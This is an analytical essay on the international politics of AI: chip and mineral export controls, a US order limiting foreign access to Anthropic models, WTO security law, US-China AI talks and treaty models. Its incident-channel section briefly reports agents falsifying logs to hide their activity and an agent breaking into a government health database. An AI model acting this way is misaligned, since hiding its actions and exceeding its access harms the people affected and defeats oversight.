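China began to license exports of gallium and germanium in 2023. In December 2024, a day after new American chip controls, it banned their sale to the United States. In April 2025, during a tariff war with Trump, it required export licences for seven rare earths. Rare earths are a group of metals used in strong magnets, and China mines most of the world's supply and refines more than 90% of it.

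That October the Chinese government copied the American method. Its new rules would have required a licence for many products made outside China if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of their value. Officials were to review applications linked to advanced chips, or to AI with military potential, case by case. Beijing has long condemned Washington's "unilateral coercive measures", but these rules would have given it similar power over factories in Europe and Japan.

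Trump and Xi agreed on a truce later that month, and China suspended the October rules for a year. In November 2026 it extended the suspension by two months. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) calls the extension "a reminder of who holds the switch". VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that China similarly extended its suspension of the ban on gallium and germanium exports, though exports to American military users remain illegal.

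| Control | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| American ban on the most advanced chips for China | In force |
| American licences for H200-class chips | Available case by case, but Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| Diffusion Rule | Formally rescinded in November 2026 |
| American limit on renting chips to Chinese companies | In force, with 90 days for existing providers to get a licence |
| Chinese licences for seven rare earths | In force |
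| Chinese rules of October 2025 | On hold until 10 January 2027 |
| Chinese ban on gallium and germanium for the United States | On hold until 27 January 2027, except for military users |

### The order against Anthropic

In June 2026 the American government used the same export control system against an American company. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed his order on voluntary access to new models, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that it would need a licence before giving any foreign person access to its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The requirement also covered access by Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites reports that another American company had warned officials of a way around the models' safeguards that would let users find unknown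 software flaws and write code to exploit them.

Anthropic said the weakness was minor and that other models shared it. The company couldn't distinguish foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone. On 26 June Lutnick allowed selected "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. He lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again by 1 July.

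The Commerce Department often sends companies private letters telling them that they need a licence to supply a particular Chinese buyer. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), it had never sent one covering every foreign national before the Anthropic directive. Mayer Brown, an American law firm, considers it also new to treat the use of a model over the internet as an export. One of the legal grounds concerned foreign military intelligence, above all in countries such as China and Russia, but the directive applied to Canadians too. S&P Global (2026) reports that no other agency formally reviewed the decision, and that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), said the law did not require a review.

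This was a securitising act by Floyd's test, since officials applied existing security machinery to a product it had never covered, citing a threat. They made the case in an unpublished letter, so neither Congress nor the public could judge the threat before the order took effect. The government could answer that a tool for breaking into computers can do harm within hours, and that officials lifted the order after 18 days. Just Security adds that, without broader safety rules for AI, the Commerce Department may have only one-off private orders to use. If so, the administration's reluctance to regulate made an emergency measure more likely.

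Some of the harm fell on allies. Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it within days. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said it was "never a good idea to have one option". Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argues that shutting out foreign safety institutes just before the UN Dialogue in Geneva weakened the evidence that governments would need in a shared crisis. But 163 countries still sent delegations to the Dialogue. In Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment doubts that the risk of losing customers will restrain Washington, because no other country is close to the US in data centres or chips.

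### The security exception in trade law

World trade rules already let a government treat a commercial question as a security one. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which the World Trade Organization administers, forbids most export bans and discrimination between members. However, Article XXI lets a member take any action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests, if the action concerns nuclear materials, military supplies, war or another "emergency in international relations".

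For decades governments let each state judge whether its national security justified a trade restriction. When Czechoslovakia complained about American export licences in 1949, GATT members rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1. The United States still argues that no outsider may review a claim of national security. In terms of securitisation theory, the state claiming a threat would then also be the only audience that decides whether to accept the claim.

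Since 2019, WTO dispute panels have reviewed governments' claims that national security justifies trade restrictions. In a case that year about Russian limits on Ukrainian goods in transit, a panel ruled that it could decide for itself whether an emergency existed. Russia could define its own security interests, but it had to do so in good faith, and its measures had to be a plausible way of protecting them. Russia won because, given its conflict with Ukraine, its limits met that standard. In 2020 a panel accepted part of Saudi Arabia's security defence in a dispute with Qatar. It rejected the defence for Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute a pirate broadcaster, which had no plausible connection to the crisis between the two countries. In December 2022 panels rejected the American security defence in cases about tariffs on steel and aluminium and labels on goods from Hong Kong.

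The United States appealed against the 2022 rulings. They have no binding force because the WTO's appeal body has had too few members to hear cases since 2019, when Washington's blocking of appointments left it short. In the same month as the rulings, China complained to the WTO about the chip controls. The United States replied that the WTO was not the place to discuss national security, and no panel has ruled on the complaint. Washington could argue that chips indirectly supply the Chinese armed forces, but that argument would be harder to make for the Diffusion Rule's caps on chip exports to Switzerland.

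China has also turned to the WTO's national security exception. When it limited rare-earth exports in the early 2010s, it told the WTO that it was conserving a scarce resource, but it lost the case in 2014 and abolished the quotas. It now justifies its mineral export licences on national security grounds, a defence that is almost impossible to overturn while the WTO's appeal system is blocked.

### Delay and leverage

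Defenders of the chip controls argue that they slow China's development of dangerous systems and give the United States something to trade for limits on AI. The evidence for delay is fairly good. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Chinese companies have also rented a lot of computing capacity abroad, which they probably would not have done if they could have bought equally good chips at home. But the delay may be short. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that Chinese models were about six months behind, and nobody knows how large the gap would be without the controls.

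The argument about leverage is based on the fact that developers train the most capable models on very large numbers of chips that few companies can design or make. It's also easier to count chips than to inspect software. Governments could therefore agree to limit the computing power used in a training run, and check compliance through sales records, power use and visits to data centres. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of the model they are training, so that inspectors could later tell whether the owner had broken a limit.

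Location checks would be a simpler start. A server sends a chip a message and times the signed reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 km of the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in mainland China. The check limits where the chip can be but doesn't show what it is computing.

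An American industry association called chip tracking "potentially infeasible". Nvidia is a member, but Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports a congressman's account that the company's staff told him privately they could do it. On 30 November Nvidia said it would require some foreign customers to install software that can show American auditors where their chips are. The tracking bill lets officials choose periodic inspections instead. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that owners could move smuggled chips before a scheduled visit, and that nuclear inspectors sometimes come at short notice to prevent similar evasion.

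Even perfect tracking of this kind would only give one government information about its customers. A limit on both powers would also require foreign inspectors in American data centres, and the US government, which "totally rejects" global control of AI, has shown no interest in admitting them. Washington has so far used its leverage to obtain minerals and revenue rather than a limit on AI. Lutnick said in July 2025 that permission to sell China a weaker Nvidia chip was part of a deal over rare-earth magnets, and a 25% American tariff applies to H200s on their way to China.

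### Self-reliance and resentment

Opponents say that the controls push China to make its own chips, which would end American leverage. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that Chinese chips had already taken over the domestic market. In 2015, seven years before the American ban, China set targets for making its own chips, so the controls probably hastened an existing policy. Beijing's reluctance to admit the H200 suggests that lifting a control doesn't restore China's earlier dependence on American chips. American software also cannot track Chinese-made chips.

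The controls also make American proposals on safety look self-serving. Three weeks before the 2022 rule, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. That gives Chinese officials reason to suspect that a limit on training runs is meant to preserve the lead. At the two governments' talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, China protested against American restrictions. But China had signed the Bletchley declaration two weeks after the United States tightened its chip rules in October 2023, and it has since agreed to a new dialogue. The controls have strained the talks but not prevented them, and their effect on a more demanding proposal is untested.

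Developing countries complained about export controls long before the first chip rule. In December 2021, China won a General Assembly vote by 78 to 53 for a resolution criticising undue restrictions on technology for peaceful use. Most Western governments opposed it. The Diffusion Rule annoyed a more varied group, since its caps applied to Poland, Switzerland and Israel as well as to India and Brazil.

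The November 2026 rule is easier to describe as a division between rich and poor. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that it exempts qualifying buyers in the five newly restricted countries if their headquarters are in the United States. An American company in Jakarta may therefore not need a licence where an Indonesian competitor does. Five days after the rule took effect, Brazil voted for Russia's UN resolution on access to AI, though it might well have done so anyway. The United States replies that a licence requirement is not a ban and that smuggling through the region is real. On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, a Singapore company it suspects of diverting chips to China, to the Entity List along with six other Southeast Asian firms.

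### Two models for sharing and withholding

The Non-Proliferation Treaty combines denial with a promise of access. States without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and accept inspections. In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits members to "the fullest possible exchange" of it. The five recognised nuclear powers also promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

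The bargain has held despite some trouble. India, which never joined the treaty, tested a bomb in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on stricter export conditions, which many developing countries saw as a broken promise. The exporters had reason to be careful. A 2009 study by Matthew Fuhrmann, who also helped to measure the treaty's effect, found that countries receiving civil nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes.

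The Wassenaar Arrangement, set up in 1996, offers much less. Its 42 members, mostly Western but including Russia and India, agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods (those with civilian and military uses), and each member decides which exports to license. Its founding document states that it is not directed against any state, but China is not a member, and the arrangement offers outsiders no access in return for restraint. Members change the lists by consensus, so Russia can block additions. Western governments have therefore adopted matching rules outside the arrangement, including the 2024 limits on quantum computers.

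Wassenaar members have also corrected a bad rule together. In 2013 they put software for breaking into computers on the list. Security researchers protested that the wording would stop them from sharing reports of flaws across borders, and in 2017 the members agreed on exceptions. The correction took four years, compared with 18 days for Lutnick's order, but it gave every member the same text.

### What an AI bargain would need

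A nuclear-style bargain on AI would offer countries chips, models or computing time if they accepted checks on their use. A supplier could rent out computing power and cut it off if the user broke the terms, which is harder to do with a reactor. Most countries have no plans to train the most advanced models, so they would give up little by promising not to, and the promise would have little effect, as with the satellite pledge.

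Permitted and forbidden uses would be harder to separate for AI than for uranium. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 3–5%, while weapons usually need about 90%, and inspectors can measure the difference. But the same AI chips can train a medical model or a hacking tool, and one model may do both jobs. A limit on training would catch only the largest projects.

The suppliers would also have to cooperate, as Washington and Moscow did against the spread of nuclear weapons. Today a government that dislikes American terms can download a Chinese model instead. The existing bargains are about allegiance. For example, before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati company G42 in 2024, G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. That condition did not set safety requirements for G42's models.

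Finally, buyers would need to trust that access would last. The Anthropic episode has a parallel in the nuclear trade. After Congress tightened the conditions for nuclear exports in 1978, the United States stopped supplying fuel to India's Tarapur power station, despite an earlier contract. Such worries led the International Atomic Energy Agency to open a fuel bank in Kazakhstan, which since 2019 has held uranium for members that lose their supplier for political reasons. An AI equivalent would be an internationally managed reserve of computing power. To create one, the United States or China would have to license chips for a data centre that it could not switch off.

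## Can a deal between two powers, or a treaty without them, do better?

Neither the United States nor China has offered chips for an international reserve of computing power, but governments that want limits on AI before every state agrees have other options. The two countries can deal with each other directly, as they began to do in 2024. Willing states can write a treaty without the great powers, as they did for landmines. Governments can also stop treating AI as an emergency and rely on ordinary regulation and technical cooperation.

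### One sentence from Lima

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* calls this the first agreement of its kind between the two countries and notes that China had reportedly resisted nuclear arms talks for months. It was still the two governments' only concrete understanding on AI in mid-2026, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

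The sentence committed the United States to nothing new, since Washington had made the same promise with Britain and France in 2022. It was a bigger commitment for China, but it covers only the last step, the launch order. Software could still judge whether a radar signal is a missile and brief a leader who has minutes to respond. When the General Assembly voted a year later on keeping people in control of the whole chain of nuclear command, the United States voted against and China abstained. Neither government can inspect the other's command system, so if the promise has any effect, it is probably inside each government, where an official who wanted to automate a launch order would have to contradict the president's public promise.

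Trump and Xi may have gone further in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that they had agreed that "no major military operation" should begin without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese account is vaguer. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control.

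Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, an article on a Czech news site, points out that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. It also asks whether one approval could cover an entire operation or a commander would have to confirm each strike. American forces in Iran struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, so one officer confirming them in turn would have had less than 90 seconds for each. Both governments published the Lima sentence, but the evidence for the Shenzhen understanding on military operations is Bessent's account.

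### What an incident channel would need

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) quotes Bessent's promise to "set up a protocol" to keep advanced models away from non-state actors. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, chaired the first session in the United States in September. During Xi's state visit soon afterwards, the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House did not define an incident. Taiwan's *United Daily News* reported that the two sides had set the next session for 27 November, but in early December public reports did not make clear whether it had taken place.

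Suppose an AI agent built by an American company accidentally breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers. The company would first have to notice and tell its own government. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would need rules requiring major developers to report serious incidents. Trump's June order covers voluntary access to models before release, not accidents afterwards. Since November 2025, Chinese rules have required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but these rules mainly apply to the victim of a break-in, not the developer of the agent that caused it. The company may also not know what happened. In the Hugging Face incident, nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

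American officials must then decide whether the accident is serious enough to report. Triolo thinks unauthorised access by an autonomous agent would be a likely trigger, while Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. Reporting all such access might produce so many notices that the important ones got lost, but if officials reported only serious harm, they might stay silent about an intrusion that the other side had already found and mistaken for preparation for war.

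The officials who handle the message also need to understand it, and Asia Society sees a shortage of such officials as the main weakness on both sides. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has more experience testing models than any other US government body, but no power over their release. The NSA has much more influence, but sending an espionage agency to talk to Beijing would be awkward. Bessent's staff is small, and the Treasury has little experience with AI. China has not clearly given any agency the power to assess the risks of the most advanced models. Asia Society believes the 2024 Geneva talks lapsed after the change of US president mainly because generalists from the foreign ministries and the White House had run them.

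Even a prompt and competent warning helps only if the other side believes it. To show that a break-in was an accident, the American government might have to hand over logs that reveal how the model works and where its safeguards failed. Triolo thinks the channel's survival in a crisis will depend on how well both sides protect such information. The other side also has to take the call, and China's defence minister declined one from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

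A government also needs a reason to call. Let *p* be the chance that China would discover the break-in and take it for an attack, *H* the harm that Chinese retaliation would do to the United States, and *c* the harm to the United States from admitting the accident. If China would believe the warning and hold back, Washington should call when *pH* is greater than *c*. With invented values of *H* = 100 and *c* = 5, it should call if *p* exceeds 5%. Governments would therefore mostly report accidents that the other side was likely to find anyway. A promise not to use a warning as grounds for sanctions would lower *c* and lead them to report more accidents.

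A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a closer model for the channel than the "red telephone" to which people have compared it. The two countries promised to notify each other at once of any accidental or unauthorised event that could lead to a nuclear detonation. The agreement defined the event and made the call a duty, but the White House's announcement did neither.

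### A security problem in the trade talks

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the first session as part of its economic and trade consultations with the United States. Quartz (2026) reported before the talks that Beijing wanted technical rather than political talks. The trade setting could help desecuritise AI, because trade negotiators are used to exchanging one interest for another, but it also means a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt the warnings.

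But the same American officials are tightening the restrictions. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule against renting chips to Chinese companies. The Commerce Department issued it three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent has argued that American laboratories must stay ahead because their lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. In a speech on 10 November he promised to exchange methods for testing models before release, and The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expects competition to continue alongside efforts to reduce risk.

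In 2012 the political scientist Lene Hansen distinguished several forms of desecuritisation. In change through stabilisation, rivals agree on terms that let them conduct politics without settling their conflict, as in Cold War détente. In replacement, one issue leaves the security agenda as another enters it. The US-China dialogue has something of both. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* lists possible subjects from Bessent's remarks, including uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors. The two governments can cooperate against these dangers without calling each other harmless. So far the dialogue has given them an official forum for treating AI as a security issue, while making it a little less likely that an accident will start a conflict.

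Other countries have no voice in a channel between the United States and China. In September, Australia disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health database. The channel is meant for this kind of accident, but it would not oblige Washington to warn Canberra. The UN's scientific panel, by contrast, sent its account of the Hugging Face incident to all governments. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry, asked whether the bilateral talks were enough for global governance, replied that the UN should be the main channel. A joint policy to keep capable models from non-state actors could also restrict the downloadable models that companies and universities in poorer countries rely on, and these users would have no part in the decision.

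### Treaties among the willing

The landmine treaty began with a failure in the forum that now deals with autonomous weapons. In May 1996 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, working by consensus, restricted anti-personnel mines but did not ban them. That October the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments that wanted a ban to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign one. The rules for the final negotiations, in Oslo, allowed adoption by a two-thirds vote. The United States wanted an exception for its mines in Korea and withdrew when the others refused. That December, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa.

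Norway started a similar process for cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, after the Geneva talks stalled in 2006. That process produced a treaty in 2008. In 2017, 122 states adopted a ban on nuclear weapons at a UN conference that the nuclear-armed states boycotted.

| Treaty | Among those outside it | What outsiders did later |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | China, India, Russia, United States | Legal trade almost ended, but Russia laid mines widely in Ukraine from 2022 and the United States began sending them to Ukraine in 2024 |
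| Cluster munitions, 2008 | China, India, Russia, United States | The last American maker stopped in 2016, but Russia used them in Ukraine and the United States sent them there from 2023 |
| Nuclear weapons, 2017 | All nine nuclear-armed states | China's arsenal grew from about 350 warheads in 2021 to about 600 in 2025 |

The landmine treaty has the best claim to have influenced countries that didn't join, but some of their restraint came before it. The United States last used anti-personnel mines in quantity in 1991 and banned their export in 1992. The political scientist Adam Bower argues in *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017) that a treaty of this kind can still change what non-members feel obliged to justify. In 2014 Barack Obama promised to follow the treaty's main rules everywhere except Korea. Donald Trump dropped the promise in 2020, and Joe Biden restored it in 2022 but later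 approved mines for Ukraine. These repeated policy statements give Bower's view some support, but the treaty didn't prevent the transfer.

The effect on members is clearer, since they have destroyed more than 55 million mines. The Landmine Monitor, a research project run by campaigners, recorded more than 9,000 people killed or injured by mines and other abandoned explosives in 1999, about 3,500 in 2013 and more than 6,000 in 2024. Clearance and the end of several wars contributed to the fall, and new wars contributed to the rise.

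### Finland's mines

Finland is a test of whether such a treaty can restrain a government that wants the weapon. Its generals regarded mines as important for defending the long border with Russia, and Finland stayed out until 2012. It then joined and destroyed about a million mines. The selection effect can't easily explain this, because Finland gave up a weapon its army valued.

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Finland reconsidered its membership, and in June 2025 its parliament voted 157 to 18 to leave the treaty. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland also left, and all five withdrawals had taken effect by the end of February 2026. These were successful securitisations in the Copenhagen School's sense, with a named enemy, an argument about national survival and parliaments that accepted it. The treaty restrained Finland for thirteen years, but only while the perceived danger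 stayed low enough.

The rules did slow the exits and make them public. A member must give six months' notice and explain its reasons, and a member at war when the six months end stays bound until the war is over. Ukraine therefore could not leave, so in July 2025 it told the UN that it was suspending the treaty's operation, which the text does not provide for. Lithuania had already become the first country to leave the cluster munitions treaty, in March 2025. More than 150 states remain in the landmine treaty. Few of them border a hostile great power, so these exits do not show that the rest will follow.

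### A treaty on autonomous weapons, and Nairobi

More than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on autonomous weapons before the review conference in November 2026 settled for two more years of consensus talks. They could follow the Canadian example and write a treaty outside those talks. The landmine treaty also provides an answer to the objection that nobody can verify human control by looking at a weapon. It bans mines that explode from the "presence, proximity or contact of a person". Members may use a Claymore, a mine that fires steel balls in one direction, if a soldier sets it off, but not with a tripwire. They accepted this rule even though no inspector can tell from a stockpile how the mines will be set off.

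Other conditions are worse for a treaty on autonomous weapons than they were for the landmine treaty. Most of America's NATO allies joined that treaty, so American forces had to plan around it in joint operations. Britain, France, Germany and Turkey now prefer a non-binding text on autonomous weapons, which would leave Washington under much less pressure from its allies. Clearance teams can also find a mine and identify its maker, while the wreckage of a drone may not show whether a person chose its last target. In 1997 mines were an old weapon of declining value to rich armies, whereas autonomous weapons are becoming more useful.

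A treaty that bans machines from targeting people might still gain many members, because armies could keep automatic defences against missiles. A broader ban would probably resemble the nuclear treaty, whose members mostly had nothing to give up. Its supporters would get a clear legal standard, which campaigners and parliaments in non-member countries could cite. But they would have no say over how Russia, China and the United States fight, even though the civilians most exposed to those armies' weapons might live in member states. States that fear attack would object that majority voting lets distant governments outvote them on weapons they think they need, leaving them to sign or stay away.

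At the REAIM summit planned for Nairobi in April 2027, Kenya could put the Shenzhen understanding into the draft, with a definition of a major military operation, and invite the United States and China to endorse it. Endorsement by both would turn a private understanding into a public promise to other countries, while refusal by both would show other governments how little weight to give the understanding. The summit could also start a treaty process, as the Ottawa conference did in 1996, but the 45 states that signed the last REAIM text have so far accepted only voluntary principles. Most of them are European, so African signatures would matter in themselves.

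### Back to ordinary regulation

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells want governments to treat AI more like medicines and aircraft. Gilad Abiri (2026), a law professor writing in the Chinese news outlet Caixin, draws a similar conclusion from the US-China talks. He welcomes the incident channel but notes that it works only after something has gone wrong, so the natural next subject is what developers must do before they release a powerful system. China already requires official assessment of public chatbots, and Bessent's promise to exchange testing methods concerns the same subject but creates no duty.

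Aviation shows how ordinary procedures can work between rivals, although a government can still withhold findings by citing national security. Under a 1944 convention, the country where an airliner crashes leads the investigation and the country that built it takes part, with the purpose of preventing future accidents, not assigning blame. American investigators helped examine the flight recorders of a China Eastern airliner that crashed in March 2022 with 132 people on board. But China's regulator had published no final report by 2025, when it reportedly refused a request for information, saying disclosure could endanger national security.

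Governments can also cooperate on research that gives rivals little advantage. Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, consider how far joint work would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. They conclude that verification methods and shared protocols are the most promising areas.

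| Subject | What governments could share | What might leak |
|---|---|---|
| Checks on a future limit, such as locating chips | Methods and trial results | Little about models, though a known weakness would help cheats |
| Tests for biological or nuclear misuse | How to run a test and judge the result | The questions, if they contain dangerous knowledge |
| Ways to keep models under control | Training and monitoring techniques | Techniques that also make models more useful |
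| Tests of hacking ability | General standards for scoring | Working attacks and a country's own weak points |

Methods for controlling AI are hard to share because they can also make models more commercially valuable. Training models on people's ratings of their answers began partly as safety research, and it later helped to make ChatGPT a commercial success. Tests for misuse may be a better place to start. Asia Society reports that American nuclear laboratories have tested Anthropic's models under Top Secret conditions since April 2024. The resulting method for detecting dangerous nuclear questions is going to other developers through an industry body, although the tests remain secret. Neither the United States nor China wants AI to help terrorists build nuclear weapons, and China's AI safety framework lists nuclear, biological and chemical misuse as a risk. Cyber security is more sensitive,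 because the United States accuses China of hacking its infrastructure and copying its models.

Technical work can also prepare an agreement that politicians are not ready to sign. From 1976, seismologists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to design a worldwide network for detecting underground nuclear tests. They ran large trials before negotiators finished a complete test ban in 1996. That treaty has never entered into force, but its network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests.

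### When an alarm is justified

Floyd thinks securitisation is sometimes right. In *The Morality of Security* (2019) she adapts just war theory to it. There must be a real threat to survival, and whatever is under threat must deserve protection, which for her depends on whether it meets basic human needs. The actor must sincerely intend to remove the threat, expect to do more good than harm, and have a better chance of success by securitising than by other means. The measures must suit the threat, do as little harm as possible, respect basic rights, and end when the threat does. Her test of whether an issue has become securitised, by contrast, does not require sincerity. In *The Duty to Secure* (2024) she argues that governments can be obliged to securitise a grave threat when less drastic measures have failed.

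By these standards, protecting people from an AI-designed pathogen could justify emergency powers if the evidence showed the danger was real, but protecting America's share of the AI market could not. The order against Anthropic in June 2026 had a respectable aim and was brief, but it fell well short of the requirement to do as little harm as possible because it cut off allies and the company's own foreign staff. Floyd's first condition is the hardest to apply to AI, because researchers disagree about how likely a loss of control is, and a government with secret evidence can declare it met.

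Security language also brings attention and money that ordinary regulation may not. Trump revoked Biden's general safety rules in 2025, but a year later he ordered classified tests of models' hacking abilities. Asia Society calls this the first American framework for classified national security testing of frontier models. The Carnegie Endowment likewise cited the danger of AI attacks on banks to argue for talks with Beijing, since people can misuse a model anywhere, no matter where it was built. But security language narrows the view of the problem. The June framework concentrates on cyber attacks and gives less attention to biological risks, the control of autonomous systems and wider social harms.

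Ordinary regulation leaves people out as well. American and Chinese regulators answer to their own governments, so a user in Nairobi has no right to object if those regulators approve a model that works badly in Swahili. Technical talks would give the most influence to countries with advanced laboratories. Governments that face an armed enemy may also lose a way to get help, because small states attract it by calling for urgent defence. Ukraine's officials could not sensibly discuss autonomous drones as a question of product safety while Russia was using drones against Ukrainian cities.
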